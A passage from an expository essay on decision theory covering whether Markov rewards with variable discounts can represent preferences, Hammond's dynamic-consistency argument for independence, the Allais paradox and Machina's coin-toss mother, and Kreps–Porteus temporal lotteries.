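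Using a separate multiplier for each path solves the problem. If a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, waiting one step is worth 25 + 35 = 60, and staying forever is worth 25 / (1 − 0.5) = 50. If a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875, waiting one step is worth 70, and staying forever is worth 0.

A fixed discount is good enough if we care only about the agent's best plan. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the right utility both to the best plan and to any single action followed by the best plan. But that reward function can rank worse plans in the wrong order, as it does with the high and middle paths. To get the right behaviour alone, we could reward the agent for following the desired policy, as in Shah's construction, but a utility function that represents preferences has to rank the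 other plans correctly too.

Earlier work by Meyer and by Epstein had ruled out multipliers greater than 1. Suppose a step has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 2, and we put it in front of a continuation worth 10. The result is worth 20, and if we keep adding the same step we get 40, 80 and so on without limit, which can't happen if utilities are bounded. Pitis replies that the agent may not be able to repeat the step. For example, a chess player needn't evaluate a game in which somebody plays e4 on every move, because no such game is possible. Pitis therefore allows multipliers above 1, as long as what happens in the distant future eventually stops making a difference.

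### Plain sums and end states

If utility is simply the sum of the rewards, every multiplier is 1. Memorylessness isn't enough for this, so Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace it with a stronger axiom, additivity. Let h and h′ be two histories that end in state s, let L and M be lotteries over continuations from s, and let N and K be any lotteries. Additivity requires that

p(h·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(h·M) + (1 − p)K

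exactly when the same holds with h′ in place of h. So we can change the past in one branch of each lottery, even if the other branches differ.

To see why this makes the multiplier 1, take a continuation τ worth 10. The agent is obviously indifferent between an even chance of τ or nothing and an even chance of nothing or τ, since these are the same lottery. Additivity allows us to put t in front of the first result each time. The agent must then be indifferent between

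- an even chance of t followed by τ, or nothing
- an even chance of t alone, or τ.

With a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, the first lottery is worth 3.5 and the second 6, so the agent violates additivity. With a multiplier of 1, both are worth 6. The environment can still cause discounting. If there is a 10% chance at each step that everything ends, later rewards count for less because the agent may never receive them.

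For some goals, only the final result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, freestyle swimming and tennis as examples, in contrast to gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where judges score the performance. Their strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, lets us replace the continuations in one branch of each lottery with others that start from a different state and take a different route, as long as the probabilities of the final states stay the same. If every state is reachable from some starting state, the utility of a history that goes from s to s′ is then

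u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s),

where the potential function φ gives each state a number. Any round trip has a utility of φ(s) − φ(s) = 0. So if the states are cities, the taxi circuit from San Francisco through Berkeley and San Jose is worth exactly as much as staying put. If a state also includes how much money the agent has, the circuit ends in a worse state than it began in, and the agent should stay at home. Path-obliviousness is thus a precise version of the assumption that Shah's critics needed and that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't supply.

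### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues treat histories as sequences of observations and actions, and what happens next can depend on the whole sequence. They don't assume that the world has states the agent can see. They also derive the multiplier differently, by expressing it as an indifference between two lotteries.

They want to say that putting t in front of two histories shrinks the difference between them by a factor of γ(t), without mentioning utilities. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for every transition t and all lotteries A and B,

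[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

We can check this with the earlier numbers, where A and B are worth 10 and 4, and after t they are worth 7 and 4. With γ(t) = 0.5, the two probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The lottery on the left is worth 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 4 = 6, and the one on the right is worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6. With γ(t) = 1, the two sides would be worth 5.5 and 7, so the axiom holds for 0.5 and fails for 1.

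Suppose γ(t) is 1 and the agent has an even chance of A or B, with t coming before one of them. The axiom then means that the agent doesn't mind which one t delays, even if it likes A much better than B.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies this axiom and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

with γ(t) between 0 and 1, represents it. One direction takes a single line. If B is the empty history, the axiom gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A), and u(t) is the reward.

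The formula is the same as before, but memorylessness allows any positive multiplier, while temporal γ-indifference allows any multiplier from 0 to 1. The upper limit comes from what Bowling and colleagues count as a sum of rewards, and they don't argue that a higher multiplier would be irrational. A multiplier of 0 means nothing after t matters, as at the end of a game. Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any number from 0 upwards, but their proof assumes that γ(t) is above 0. If γ(t) is 0, all continuations become equally good after t, which memorylessness forbids unless they were equally good already.

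Bowling and colleagues see the theorem as giving the conditions under which the reward hypothesis is true, rather than confirming or refuting it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) emphasise that these conditions include more than the axioms. To rank two policies, Bowling and colleagues compare the histories they produce after n steps, and prefer the policy whose histories are better for every n from some point on. Abel and Ho regard this as one natural choice among several. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives rewards and variable discounts for agents that value randomness in their own actions. It does so by applying the independence axiom only to randomness from the environment.

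### The fruit-eater's state

The fruit preferences violate memorylessness if both weeks end in the same state. Suppose the agent is in the same kitchen with the same fruit on Sunday, whether it had a week of apples (A) or a week of oranges (O). After A it prefers the orange, so memorylessness implies that it prefers the orange in that state whatever came before. After O it prefers the apple, which implies the opposite. A single function could fit both preferences only if one of the multipliers were negative, reversing the agent's ranking.

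Abel, Ho and five colleagues published a more general result in 2021. In any finite world of this kind, we can divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones so that no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. In one example, two states have the same two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. As with the fruit, which action is better in one state depends on what the agent does in the other. Bowling and colleagues show that this preference violates temporal γ-indifference.

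The obvious fix is to include the week's meals in the state, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past when preferences aren't memoryless. A and O then end in different states, so the agent can prefer the orange in one and the apple in the other. But their argument for the axiom wrongly infers that a state containing everything relevant to predicting the future should also contain everything needed to compare futures. A state that records what is in the kitchen may be all we need to predict what the agent can eat next, even though it leaves out why the agent is tired of apples.

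A complete description of Sunday would include any trace that a week of apples left in the agent. That description can account for the agent's ranking at the end of the week, if its tastes depend on its present physical condition, but not for every ranking it had beforehand. For example, someone may want their promises kept even if everybody, themselves included, has forgotten them. A past with a promise and a past without one could end in exactly the same physical state, and this person would still rank the futures differently. We therefore couldn't work out which future they wanted from that state alone, even if we could predict everything that will happen from it.

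Pitis determines how much of the past the state must include by grouping histories. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same physical state and the agent ranks all policies the same way after both. This makes preferences memoryless by construction, but there may be infinitely many groups, possibly uncountably many, even in a world with only a few physical states.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops this idea for an agent that decides how much to consume in each of a limited number of periods. He merges two histories if

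- they end in the same physical state
- the agent finds every plan equally good after either history
- the histories remain equivalent after any further step that is the same for both.

His axioms include dynamic consistency but don't require expected utility. Under them, this gives the smallest adequate addition to the physical state, in the sense that any other adequate state must make at least the same distinctions.

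How much the agent must remember depends on how its boredom works. Suppose its taste depends on how many apples it has eaten in the last seven days, and it eats one apple or one orange a day. A week with three apples at the start and a week with three apples at the end leave it with the same taste on Sunday. But by the following Wednesday only the late apples still count, so the two weeks must lead to different states. The agent therefore has to remember which fruit it ate on each of the last seven days, which gives 128 possible states. If its boredom instead fades by a fixed percentage each day and rises with each apple, it only needs to remember a single number, its current level of boredom. Economists call such a number a habit stock.

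Haskell starts from a ranking that already compares plans after different histories, such as the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one. So his method compresses the past once we have these comparisons, but it doesn't help us find them.

We can always make the agent's preferences memoryless by adding enough to the state, but then memorylessness no longer restricts them. If the state includes the whole history, no two pasts end in the same state, and the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before. This is the history-dependent reward r(t; h) again, with t described differently. Adding to the state is useful when a short summary of the past is enough, which depends on the agent's preferences.

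A larger state also can't fix a violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. They suggest adding the first reward to the state, which lets the agent behave as it wants. But suppose it ranks lotteries by the mean minus four times the variance. It prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0, but prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. This violates independence, so no reward function represents all its preferences, however much the state includes.

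### Rewards without continuity

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend the theorem to agents that violate continuity, whose utilities are Hausner's ordered lists of numbers. They also relax memorylessness to allow for endings. Each event e must either preserve the agent's ranking of everything that follows or make all continuations equally good. The formula becomes

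u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(τ),

where u and r are lists and Γ(e) is a matrix, a square table of multipliers. Each row lets a number on the list depend on itself and on the numbers above it, but never on those below. The multiplier for the number itself is always positive, unless e is an ending, in which case the whole matrix is 0.

The agent that avoids any extra risk of death shows how this works. Its first number is minus the probability of death, and its second counts the rewards of the histories in which it survives. If an event has a reward of r and a multiplier of m, and isn't an ending, the two numbers become

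u_1(e·τ) = u_1(τ) and u_2(e·τ) = (1 + u_1(τ)) · r + m · u_2(τ).

Suppose a future has a 0.9 chance of a safe continuation worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of death. Its utility is (−0.1, 9). If we put an event with a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5 in front of it, the second number becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.3. This is right because the safe history is now worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 and has a probability of 0.9.

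According to the general theorem, the list is always finite, but this seems to require a further assumption. Imagine an agent that cares only about how many days its history lasts. It compares two lotteries by finding the longest history to which they give different probabilities, and chooses the lottery that makes that history more likely. Its ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and doesn't change when a day is added to the front of every history. But for every n, the agent would accept any loss among shorter histories for a slightly better chance of n days, so no finite list is long enough. The theorem for a single infinitely bad outcome avoids this problem because it assumes continuity for all lotteries without that outcome.

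Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite world, if the multipliers on the diagonal of each matrix are below 1, some policy is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomness. Constrained decision processes are another common way to put safety first. In these, the agent maximises one total while keeping others within fixed limits, but the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

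Ties in the first number hardly ever occur in ordinary life, but they are common in models with a few states and round probabilities. In one example, leaving certain states carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one starting point, the agent gives up a high reward to reduce the risk. From another, both directions are equally dangerous, so it goes for the reward. If one direction were even slightly safer, the agent would take it regardless of the reward.

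## Whether choices after each past must agree with the original plan

An agent whose utility comes from Markov rewards can make a plan, forget everything except its current state, and still want to carry out the plan. Other agents may prefer a different plan once some of the uncertainty is resolved. Their ranking of futures after a past w then conflicts with the ranking of plans they had before w, and it isn't obvious which ranking a utility function should represent.

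Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* defines three conditions relevant to whether choices after each past must agree with the original plan. The conditions apply to decision trees, which show an agent's choices and the chance events between them in order.

- Dynamic consistency: at every later choice, the agent carries out the plan it chose at the start.
- Consequentialism: the agent's choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from there. (This isn't the moral theory of the same name.)
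- Reduction of compound lotteries: the agent ranks a plan by the overall probability of each final result, as we assumed when defining mixtures.

Each condition looks reasonable, but an agent that meets all three must also satisfy the independence axiom.

### From a two-stage tree to independence

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p. On heads the agent chooses between lotteries L and M, and on tails it gets lottery N. Before the toss, it can plan to take either L or M on heads. By reduction, it ranks these two plans in the same way as the mixtures pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N.

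Suppose the coin has landed heads. N can no longer happen, so by consequentialism the agent chooses as it would if we had offered it L or M without the coin toss. Dynamic consistency requires this choice to match its plan. So L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, which is the independence axiom.

Dynamic consistency also fails if an agent is indifferent between the two plans before the toss but prefers L to M after it, because both plans are acceptable beforehand and only one is acceptable afterwards.

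The usual defence of independence is that your pick matters only if the coin lands heads. This defence relies on the same conditions, since it assumes that you should pick before the toss what you would pick after it.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond extended this argument to all finite decision trees. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers rules that specify which options are acceptable at each choice in each tree. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum post about the article, contains a summary of its premises that the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond approved. The main ones are:

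- Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, the rule must lead to the same consequences in both, whatever their shape. Hammond calls this consequentialism, but it does the work of reduction and dynamic consistency in the argument above.
- The route doesn't matter. The rule must treat the rest of a tree as it would if the rest were the whole problem. Hammond calls this consistency, and it is what Bradley and Stefánsson call consequentialism.
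- The rule covers every finite tree whose consequences belong to a given set, and it always finds at least one option acceptable.

A rule meets these premises if and only if it maximises a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence and a related principle for events without stated probabilities. If the acceptable choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the rule maximises expected utility.

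A small tree shows why preferences must be transitive. Suppose an agent prefers L to M, M to N, and N to L. Its rule must accept at least one of the three, say L. Now suppose the agent can either take M at once or move on to a choice between L and N. The same three lotteries are achievable, so the rule must allow the agent to end up with L. But if it moves on, it takes N. We can build a similar tree if the rule accepts M or N instead, so no rule works for this agent.

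Completeness needs less argument, because the rule always accepts something. In the comments on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that this shows only that we can represent the agent's behaviour by a complete ranking, not that the agent should have complete preferences when it deliberates. Grilo agrees. An agent that can't compare two options and picks one arbitrarily looks the same as an agent that finds them equally good.

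The premises still limit how such an agent can choose. Suppose it can't compare two careers and would accept either, even if the first paid slightly more. If we record both cases as ties, the first career with the extra pay is as good as the second, which is as good as the first without it. But the agent prefers the first career with the extra pay, so the recorded preferences violate transitivity.

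### The Allais choices as a tree

Maurice Allais's 1953 example is the best-known case of people violating independence. We draw one of 100 tickets, and the agent chooses between R1 and S1 and, separately, between R2 and S2.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| S1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| R2 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
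| S2 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose S1, which makes them millionaires for certain, but prefer R2 to S2 because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

No utility function fits both choices. If $0 has utility 0, $5 million has utility 1 and $1 million has utility x, then S1 is better than R1 when x > 0.89x + 0.1, and S2 is better than R2 when 0.11x > 0.1. Both conditions reduce to x > 10/11.

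To turn the choices into trees, we first reveal only whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, the agent gets $1 million in the first tree and nothing in the second. If it isn't (an 11% chance), the agent faces the same choice in both trees, between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. So an agent that satisfies consequentialism ends up with either S1 and S2 or R1 and R2, never the popular combination of S1 and R2.

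In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines a person called Frieda who has the popular preferences and would take the sure million when she reaches the choice. This gives Frieda S1 in the first tree, as she wanted, but S2 in the second, although she would have chosen R2 at the start.

To follow her original preferences in both trees, Frieda must rank the same two futures differently depending on the past. She must prefer the sure million if the other tickets would have paid $1 million, and the gamble if they would have paid nothing.

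### Risks that are already over

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defends agents that violate independence but keep to their original plans. He rejects consequentialism for these agents, meaning that they need not evaluate their remaining choices as if past risks had never existed. He argues that a risk they have run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but can still matter to what they choose next.

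His best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to choose. She announces that heads means Abigail and tails means Benjamin. The coin lands heads. Benjamin points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses and gives the treat to Abigail.

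The mother's preferences violate independence. If she is indifferent about which child gets the treat, she should also be indifferent between giving it to Abigail for certain and giving each child an even chance, but she prefers the even chance. Benjamin's argument relies on consequentialism because it appeals only to the futures open to the mother, which are the same as they were before the toss.

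To explain why the mother refuses, the past must include both that the coin landed heads and that Benjamin would have got the treat on tails. Given this past, she has an ordinary utility function, with 1 for Abigail getting the treat and 0 for Benjamin getting it. If she now gave Abigail a chance q of the treat, Abigail's chance as seen from the start would be q/2, and the mother wants this to be as close to 1/2 as possible. Before the toss, she has no utility function over the two results, because an average of two equal numbers can't be greater than both.

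Hammond's reply is in the premises of his theorem. According to the summary in Grilo's post, the consequences include anything that ought to affect a decision, such as regret, sunk costs and even the way the agent decides. So "Abigail wins the treat in a fair toss" is a different consequence from "the mother picks Abigail".

This works fairly well for the mother, who has a good reason to distinguish the two consequences. But Hammond's rule has to cover every decision tree we can build from these consequences, including one in which "Abigail wins the treat in a fair toss" is certain. A toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair, so it's unclear what the mother would be comparing.

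The reply is weaker for Frieda. She may say that getting nothing feels worse after turning down a sure million, but Thoma points out that we can imagine a Frieda who cares only about money. We could still treat her consequences as different by including the odds in their descriptions, but then, as with Maurice's trips, we could redescribe nearly any pattern of choices as consistent.

Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a 1967 example of Peter Diamond's that resembles the mother's. They suggest that a 50% chance of getting a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. If so, sharing out the chances creates value, much as sharing out food does when a second helping is worth less than the first. They don't decide whether to include the chances in the consequences or give up the axiom.

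For a single past, the mother ranks futures the same way whether we record the fair toss in the past, as Machina would, or in the consequences, as Hammond would. Their disagreement matters more when an agent's ranking after w still violates independence, because then there is no u_w.

An agent that violates independence at the start may still have something very close to a utility function after an unlikely past. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, describes a result by Border and Segal about agents that rank the futures after a past w by their effect on the original lottery. If w was very unlikely at the start, changing what happens after it barely changes that lottery. A smooth ranking of lotteries almost satisfies independence within such a small range, just as a smooth curve looks straight from close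 up.

### Choices the agent never had to make

Border and Segal's result assumes that what happens outside w is fixed. Wakker shows why this matters. In his example, a fair coin decides which choice the agent gets. On tails it can have a gamble, which is an even chance of $100 or nothing, or a sure $40. On heads it has three options:

- X: an even chance of $112 or nothing
- Y: an even chance of $100 or nothing
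- Z: a sure $40

Wakker scores each plan with a formula that gives extra weight to certainty, using estimates by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

| Choice on heads | Score with the gamble on tails | Score with $40 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Y | 24.2 | 23.9 |
| Z | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The best plan is X on heads and the gamble on tails. Suppose the coin lands heads and we want to know how the agent ranks Y and Z. Most authors keep the planned choice on tails fixed, so Y scores 24.2 and Z scores 23.9. But if X had never been available, the best plan would have been to take $40 whether the coin landed heads or tails, and the agent would have chosen Z.

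Wakker thinks the ranking of Y and Z shouldn't depend on whether X is available. He therefore gives each option the highest score it can get with any choice on tails. The scores are 26.0 for X, 24.2 for Y and 25.7 for Z, so Z ranks above Y. With either method, the past has to include what the agent could have chosen if the coin had landed tails.

On Wakker's method, if nothing commits the mother, then choosing Abigail, choosing Benjamin and tossing again are equally good after heads, because each could be combined with a choice after tails to give both children an even chance. Her announcement rules out all but one of these combinations. Wakker therefore attributes her refusal to a commitment that comes from fairness and her relationship with the children, not to her attitude to risk.

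His method also shows a limit to Border and Segal's result. He constructs a case in which two options are equally good but need to be paired with different options on the other branch. A 50–50 mixture of the two is worse than either, even with a dollar added to every prize, and this holds however unlikely the past is. The agent's ranking therefore doesn't approach expected utility as the past becomes less likely.

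Machina accepts that it would be very hard to keep track of everything that might have happened. According to Wakker, Machina suggests we can ignore risks from long ago if their effect on the present has faded.

### Consequences in games

In a game with several moves, a player may also care about what somebody else would have done. Suppose you are arguing with your friend Barbara and decide to leave. You might slam the door if you think she would have started shouting had you stayed, and close it quietly otherwise.

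Game theorists usually assign utilities to the complete sequences of moves that players can make. "You leave and slam the door" is then the same consequence whatever Barbara would have done, so your preference violates consequentialism unless we include her hypothetical reaction in the consequence.

Even when we agree on the consequences, there are two ways to define the claim that only they matter. Under preference-based consequentialism, a player's ranking of two strategies, given what it believes about the other players, depends only on the probabilities of the consequences. Under utility-based consequentialism, the player ranks strategies by the expected value of some utility function on consequences. The utility-based version implies the preference-based one, but a three-player game shows that the converse can fail.

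In this game, the first player has three strategies, the second player chooses e or f, and the third chooses g or h. P, Q, R and S are consequences, and each dash stands for another consequence that occurs nowhere else.

| First player's strategy | e, g | e, h | f, g | f, h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | S | S |
| 3 | P | Q | P | Q |

Suppose the first player prefers strategy 3 to strategy 1 if it expects e and g, but prefers strategy 1 if it expects e and h. A utility function on consequences must then put P above R and R above Q. Suppose the player is also indifferent between strategies 2 and 3 both when it expects f and g and when it expects f and h. Then P, S and Q must all have the same utility, which is impossible because P must be above Q.

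The player can still satisfy preference-based consequentialism. No two strategies share a consequence, and two different beliefs assign the same probabilities to the consequences of at most one strategy. The condition therefore never compares the player's rankings under two different beliefs, so it rules out none of them.

If the player ranks strategies by expected utility under every belief, and no strategy is at least as good as another under all beliefs and better under some, the two versions agree in several common cases. These include games where every player sees all earlier moves, and two-player games where both players remember what they did and learned. They also cover an agent that knows its past and faces only chance, so the difference matters mainly when agents don't fully know what has happened.

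### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Anyone who keeps preferences like Frieda's has to give up one of the three conditions. Wakker lists authors who give up each one. Karni and Safra give up dynamic consistency, and Grant, Kajii and Polak give up reduction. The most common response is to give up consequentialism, as Machina and Edward McClennen do.

What an agent does depends on how it makes and keeps plans. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three kinds of agent. A naive agent, which they call myopic, does whatever looks best at each moment. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it.

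Suppose all three have Frieda's preferences in the second Allais tree, where the other tickets pay nothing. At the start, each can also pay a small fee to bind itself to the gamble.

| Agent | Expects to take | Takes, if unbound | Pays to bind itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | the gamble | the sure million | no |
| Sophisticated | the sure million | the sure million | yes |
| Resolute | the gamble | the gamble | no |

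The naive agent wrongly expects to keep to its plan, so it doesn't pay. The sophisticated agent knows that it won't keep to the plan, and it prefers R2 to S2 by enough to pay a small fee.

Robert Strotz proposed sophisticated planning in 1956, and economists often describe it as a game between an agent's present and future selves. Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2010) shows that we can instead describe it through a single agent's preferences between decision trees. Such an agent can prefer a tree that lets it commit to later choices over the same tree without that option. A ranking of lotteries alone can't express this preference, because any lottery the agent can reach by committing is one it could also have reached by choosing differently later.

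Paying the fee seems to show that something is wrong with sophisticated Frieda. If she binds herself, she ends up with $5 million minus the fee on tickets 90 to 99 and loses the fee on every other ticket. If she had kept her money and taken the gamble at the later choice, she would have been richer by the fee, whichever ticket we drew.

### Whether Frieda has to change her preferences

Thoma argues that Frieda can be rational without adopting preferences that satisfy independence. Instrumental rationality means taking good means to one's ends, so we first have to decide what Frieda's ends are.

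If her aim is always to get the best lottery still open to her, she is right to take the sure million even though she preferred R2 at the start, because the lotteries she ranked then are no longer available. If her aim is to get the best of the lotteries that were open at the start, she should take the gamble. She might have both aims and need a compromise, but even then she has no reason to change her preferences to remove the conflict.

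Thoma also thinks nobody can criticise the fee if lotteries are among Frieda's ends. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy might refuse to add extra candy for only one of them. Adding it would make one friend better off and neither worse off, but their chances would no longer be equal. Likewise, a person who cares enough about certainty could prefer a safe option that turns out worse whatever happens.

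So the argument against Frieda works only if her ends are outcomes, such as amounts of money. Paying the fee is then clearly a mistake. But Thoma argues that in that case Frieda doesn't have to follow her preferences between lotteries, because lotteries are only a means to good outcomes, and more than one attitude to risk can be reasonable. In Thoma's example, the Cookie Monster wants only cookies and likes them all equally. It could sensibly keep 40 cookies or give them up for an even chance of 100. In the same way, Frieda can refuse to pay the fee and later take the gamble, even though she would then prefer the sure million.

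Teddy Seidenfeld has objected that this plan isn't available to Frieda, because she knows she would take the sure million. Thoma replies that the plan is unavailable only because Frieda insists on following her later preference, and that she has no reason to insist if only outcomes matter.

I think the fee is a stronger argument against Frieda than Hammond's premises are, but Thoma is probably right that it doesn't show which of her preferences she must give up. Someone who thinks utilities measure how strongly an agent wants things could reply that only one of the Cookie Monster's answers serves its desires. But von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities can't settle this, because we calculate them from the agent's choices between the same lotteries.

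Thoma's solution makes it harder to define u_w from choices. If Frieda takes the gamble while preferring the sure million, her choice after w doesn't reveal ≽_w. We would have to ask what she prefers, or watch her choose in a case where she has no earlier plan to keep.

Thoma's solution also doesn't extend to Parfit's drug, where the person's preferences between outcomes change. Someone who resists the drug after becoming addicted acts against what they now want, not just against one reasonable attitude to risk. She thinks this does seem irrational.

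### Prerationality

One possible defence of Frieda is that agents may change their plans. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) gives a version of Hammond's theorem that lets the agent revise its plan at every point. Only the first step of each revised plan counts, because the agent may have a new plan by the next step.

Hammond starts with the agent's comparisons between pairs of consequences, which may be lotteries. Each comparison specifies which of the two the agent would regret choosing, given an event such as rain. The comparisons are prerational if some rule for behaving in every finite decision tree never leads to a consequence the agent would regret, given what it could still achieve. Hammond proves that they are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of Leonard Savage's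 sure-thing principle. Under this form, if two options differ only in what happens when it rains, the agent must rank them as it would if it knew it was going to rain.

Hammond uses "regret" to mean recognising a mistake that the agent could have foreseen, not disappointment at bad luck. He takes an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the new total, $2,228.41, seems only slightly higher. But he wouldn't spend $93.85 on a radio if he already had the car.

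Frieda's comparisons aren't prerational, because both of her choices in the second Allais tree are regrettable. If she takes the sure million, her overall plan is S2, which is regrettable from the start because she preferred R2. If she takes the gamble instead, that is regrettable at the moment of choice, when she prefers the sure million.

This doesn't answer Machina. Hammond gives the agent one ranking for each event, and a draw with known probabilities doesn't change the event, so Frieda's ranking has to be the same before and after the draw and in both trees. Machina would say that what she regrets can depend on the risks she has already run.

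### Pasts with probability zero

Hammond allows only positive probabilities in his trees. To see why, suppose the agent chooses between L and M on a branch with probability 0 and otherwise gets N. Both plans give N for certain, so the agent is indifferent between them at the start. If its later choices have to agree with the plan, it must also be indifferent between L and M when it reaches the branch. Since L and M can be any two lotteries, it would have to be indifferent between all lotteries.

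We therefore can't infer from an agent's original plan how it ranks the futures after a past to which it gave probability 0. Many pasts are like this if they are complete. For example, if a past includes the exact temperature in the kitchen and the agent spreads its probability smoothly over a range of temperatures, each exact value has probability 0. Using stated lotteries over whole histories avoids the problem, since w can be certain in some of them. But an agent that only makes plans using its own probabilities never has to rank those lotteries.

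In *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, Siniscalchi (2026) proposes a way for initial preferences to cover such cases. His example is a car manufacturer in the early 2000s that can research battery-powered cars, fuel-cell cars or neither. The firm is virtually certain that neither technology will work, and it won't pay anything for research, however large the possible profit. Siniscalchi calls an event implausible when an agent won't pay anything to bet on it, however large the prize.

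An expected utility maximiser assigns probability 0 to an implausible event and ignores it. But Siniscalchi's firm strictly prefers to do the research if a subsidy covers the whole cost, and it can also care about what it would do if batteries turned out to work.

Suppose the firm could then earn 10 by selling battery cars, or 8 by first spending 2 on fuel-cell research that it expects to fail. If batteries work with probability p, these plans are worth 10p and 8p. Both are worth 0 when p is 0, but selling at once is better for every positive p. Siniscalchi's method makes p positive and lets it shrink towards 0. The firm prefers one plan to another if the first is eventually better for every way of shrinking the probabilities that fits its beliefs about what would follow each event.

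This lets us use the preferences the firm had when it was sure batteries would fail to work out its ranking after they succeed. Siniscalchi proves that his theory is the smallest departure from expected utility that identifies an agent's beliefs after every event it might observe, including implausible ones.

The initial ranking has gaps, however, because the firm may have no view about which technology is more likely to work. If batteries work with probability p and fuel cells with probability p², batteries are the better bet once p is small enough, even if fuel cells would earn twice as much. If the probabilities are reversed, fuel cells are the better bet. When the firm's beliefs allow both cases, it prefers neither project, even if the profit from one doubles. The initial ranking can also violate continuity. The theory allows only finitely many events that the agent might observe, so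 it can handle the manufacturer's two technologies but not every exact temperature in the kitchen.

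## When it matters how early uncertainty is resolved

The lotteries in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem give the probability of each future, but not when the agent will find out which one it gets. People often care about this. *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory* (Pope and Selten, 2010) gives the example of someone from a family with a deadly hereditary disease, who could take a genetic test now or wait ten years to see whether they fall ill. Few people would be indifferent between these two options.

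Some reasons for wanting to know early are practical. In an example from *Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria 2016), Anna has £50 left for two dinners out. She would love the £50 steak tonight, but she needs £25 for tomorrow. She also has a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning £50. If the draw is before tonight's dinner, she can order the steak when she wins. If the draw is tomorrow, she can't risk ordering it. An ordinary utility function on meals explains why Anna prefers the early draw, because it changes what she eats. To find a preference about timing itself, we have to hold fixed everything else the agent gets.

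### Temporal lotteries

In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced temporal lotteries, which record the date of each chance event as well as its probability. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) defines them backwards from the last date, when a temporal lottery is just a payoff. At any earlier date, it is a payoff at that date and a lottery over the temporal lotteries that start at the next date.

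Skiadas (1998), in *Recursive utility and preferences for information*, gives an example in which we toss a coin every day for ten years and pay out $100 each time it lands heads. We could instead do all the tosses today and make the payments on the same days. Every sequence of payments has the same probability either way, but these are two different temporal lotteries.

Kreps and Porteus assume that, after every sequence of payoffs so far:

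- The agent's ranking of temporal lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous.
- The ranking satisfies independence when we mix lotteries that have the same date.
- If two options pay the same now, the agent ranks them now as it will rank their continuations at the next date.

The last condition is a form of dynamic consistency. The others are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which therefore hold after every past.

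Let w be the payoffs so far, c the payoff now, and L a lottery whose result the agent learns at the next date. An agent that meets the conditions scores its options by working backwards from the last date:

V_w(c, L) = g(E_L[V_wc]).

Here V_wc is the score at the next date, after the payoff c, and E_L is the expected value under L. The function g is increasing and can depend on w and c. If one of several options is chosen at random now, the agent averages their scores.

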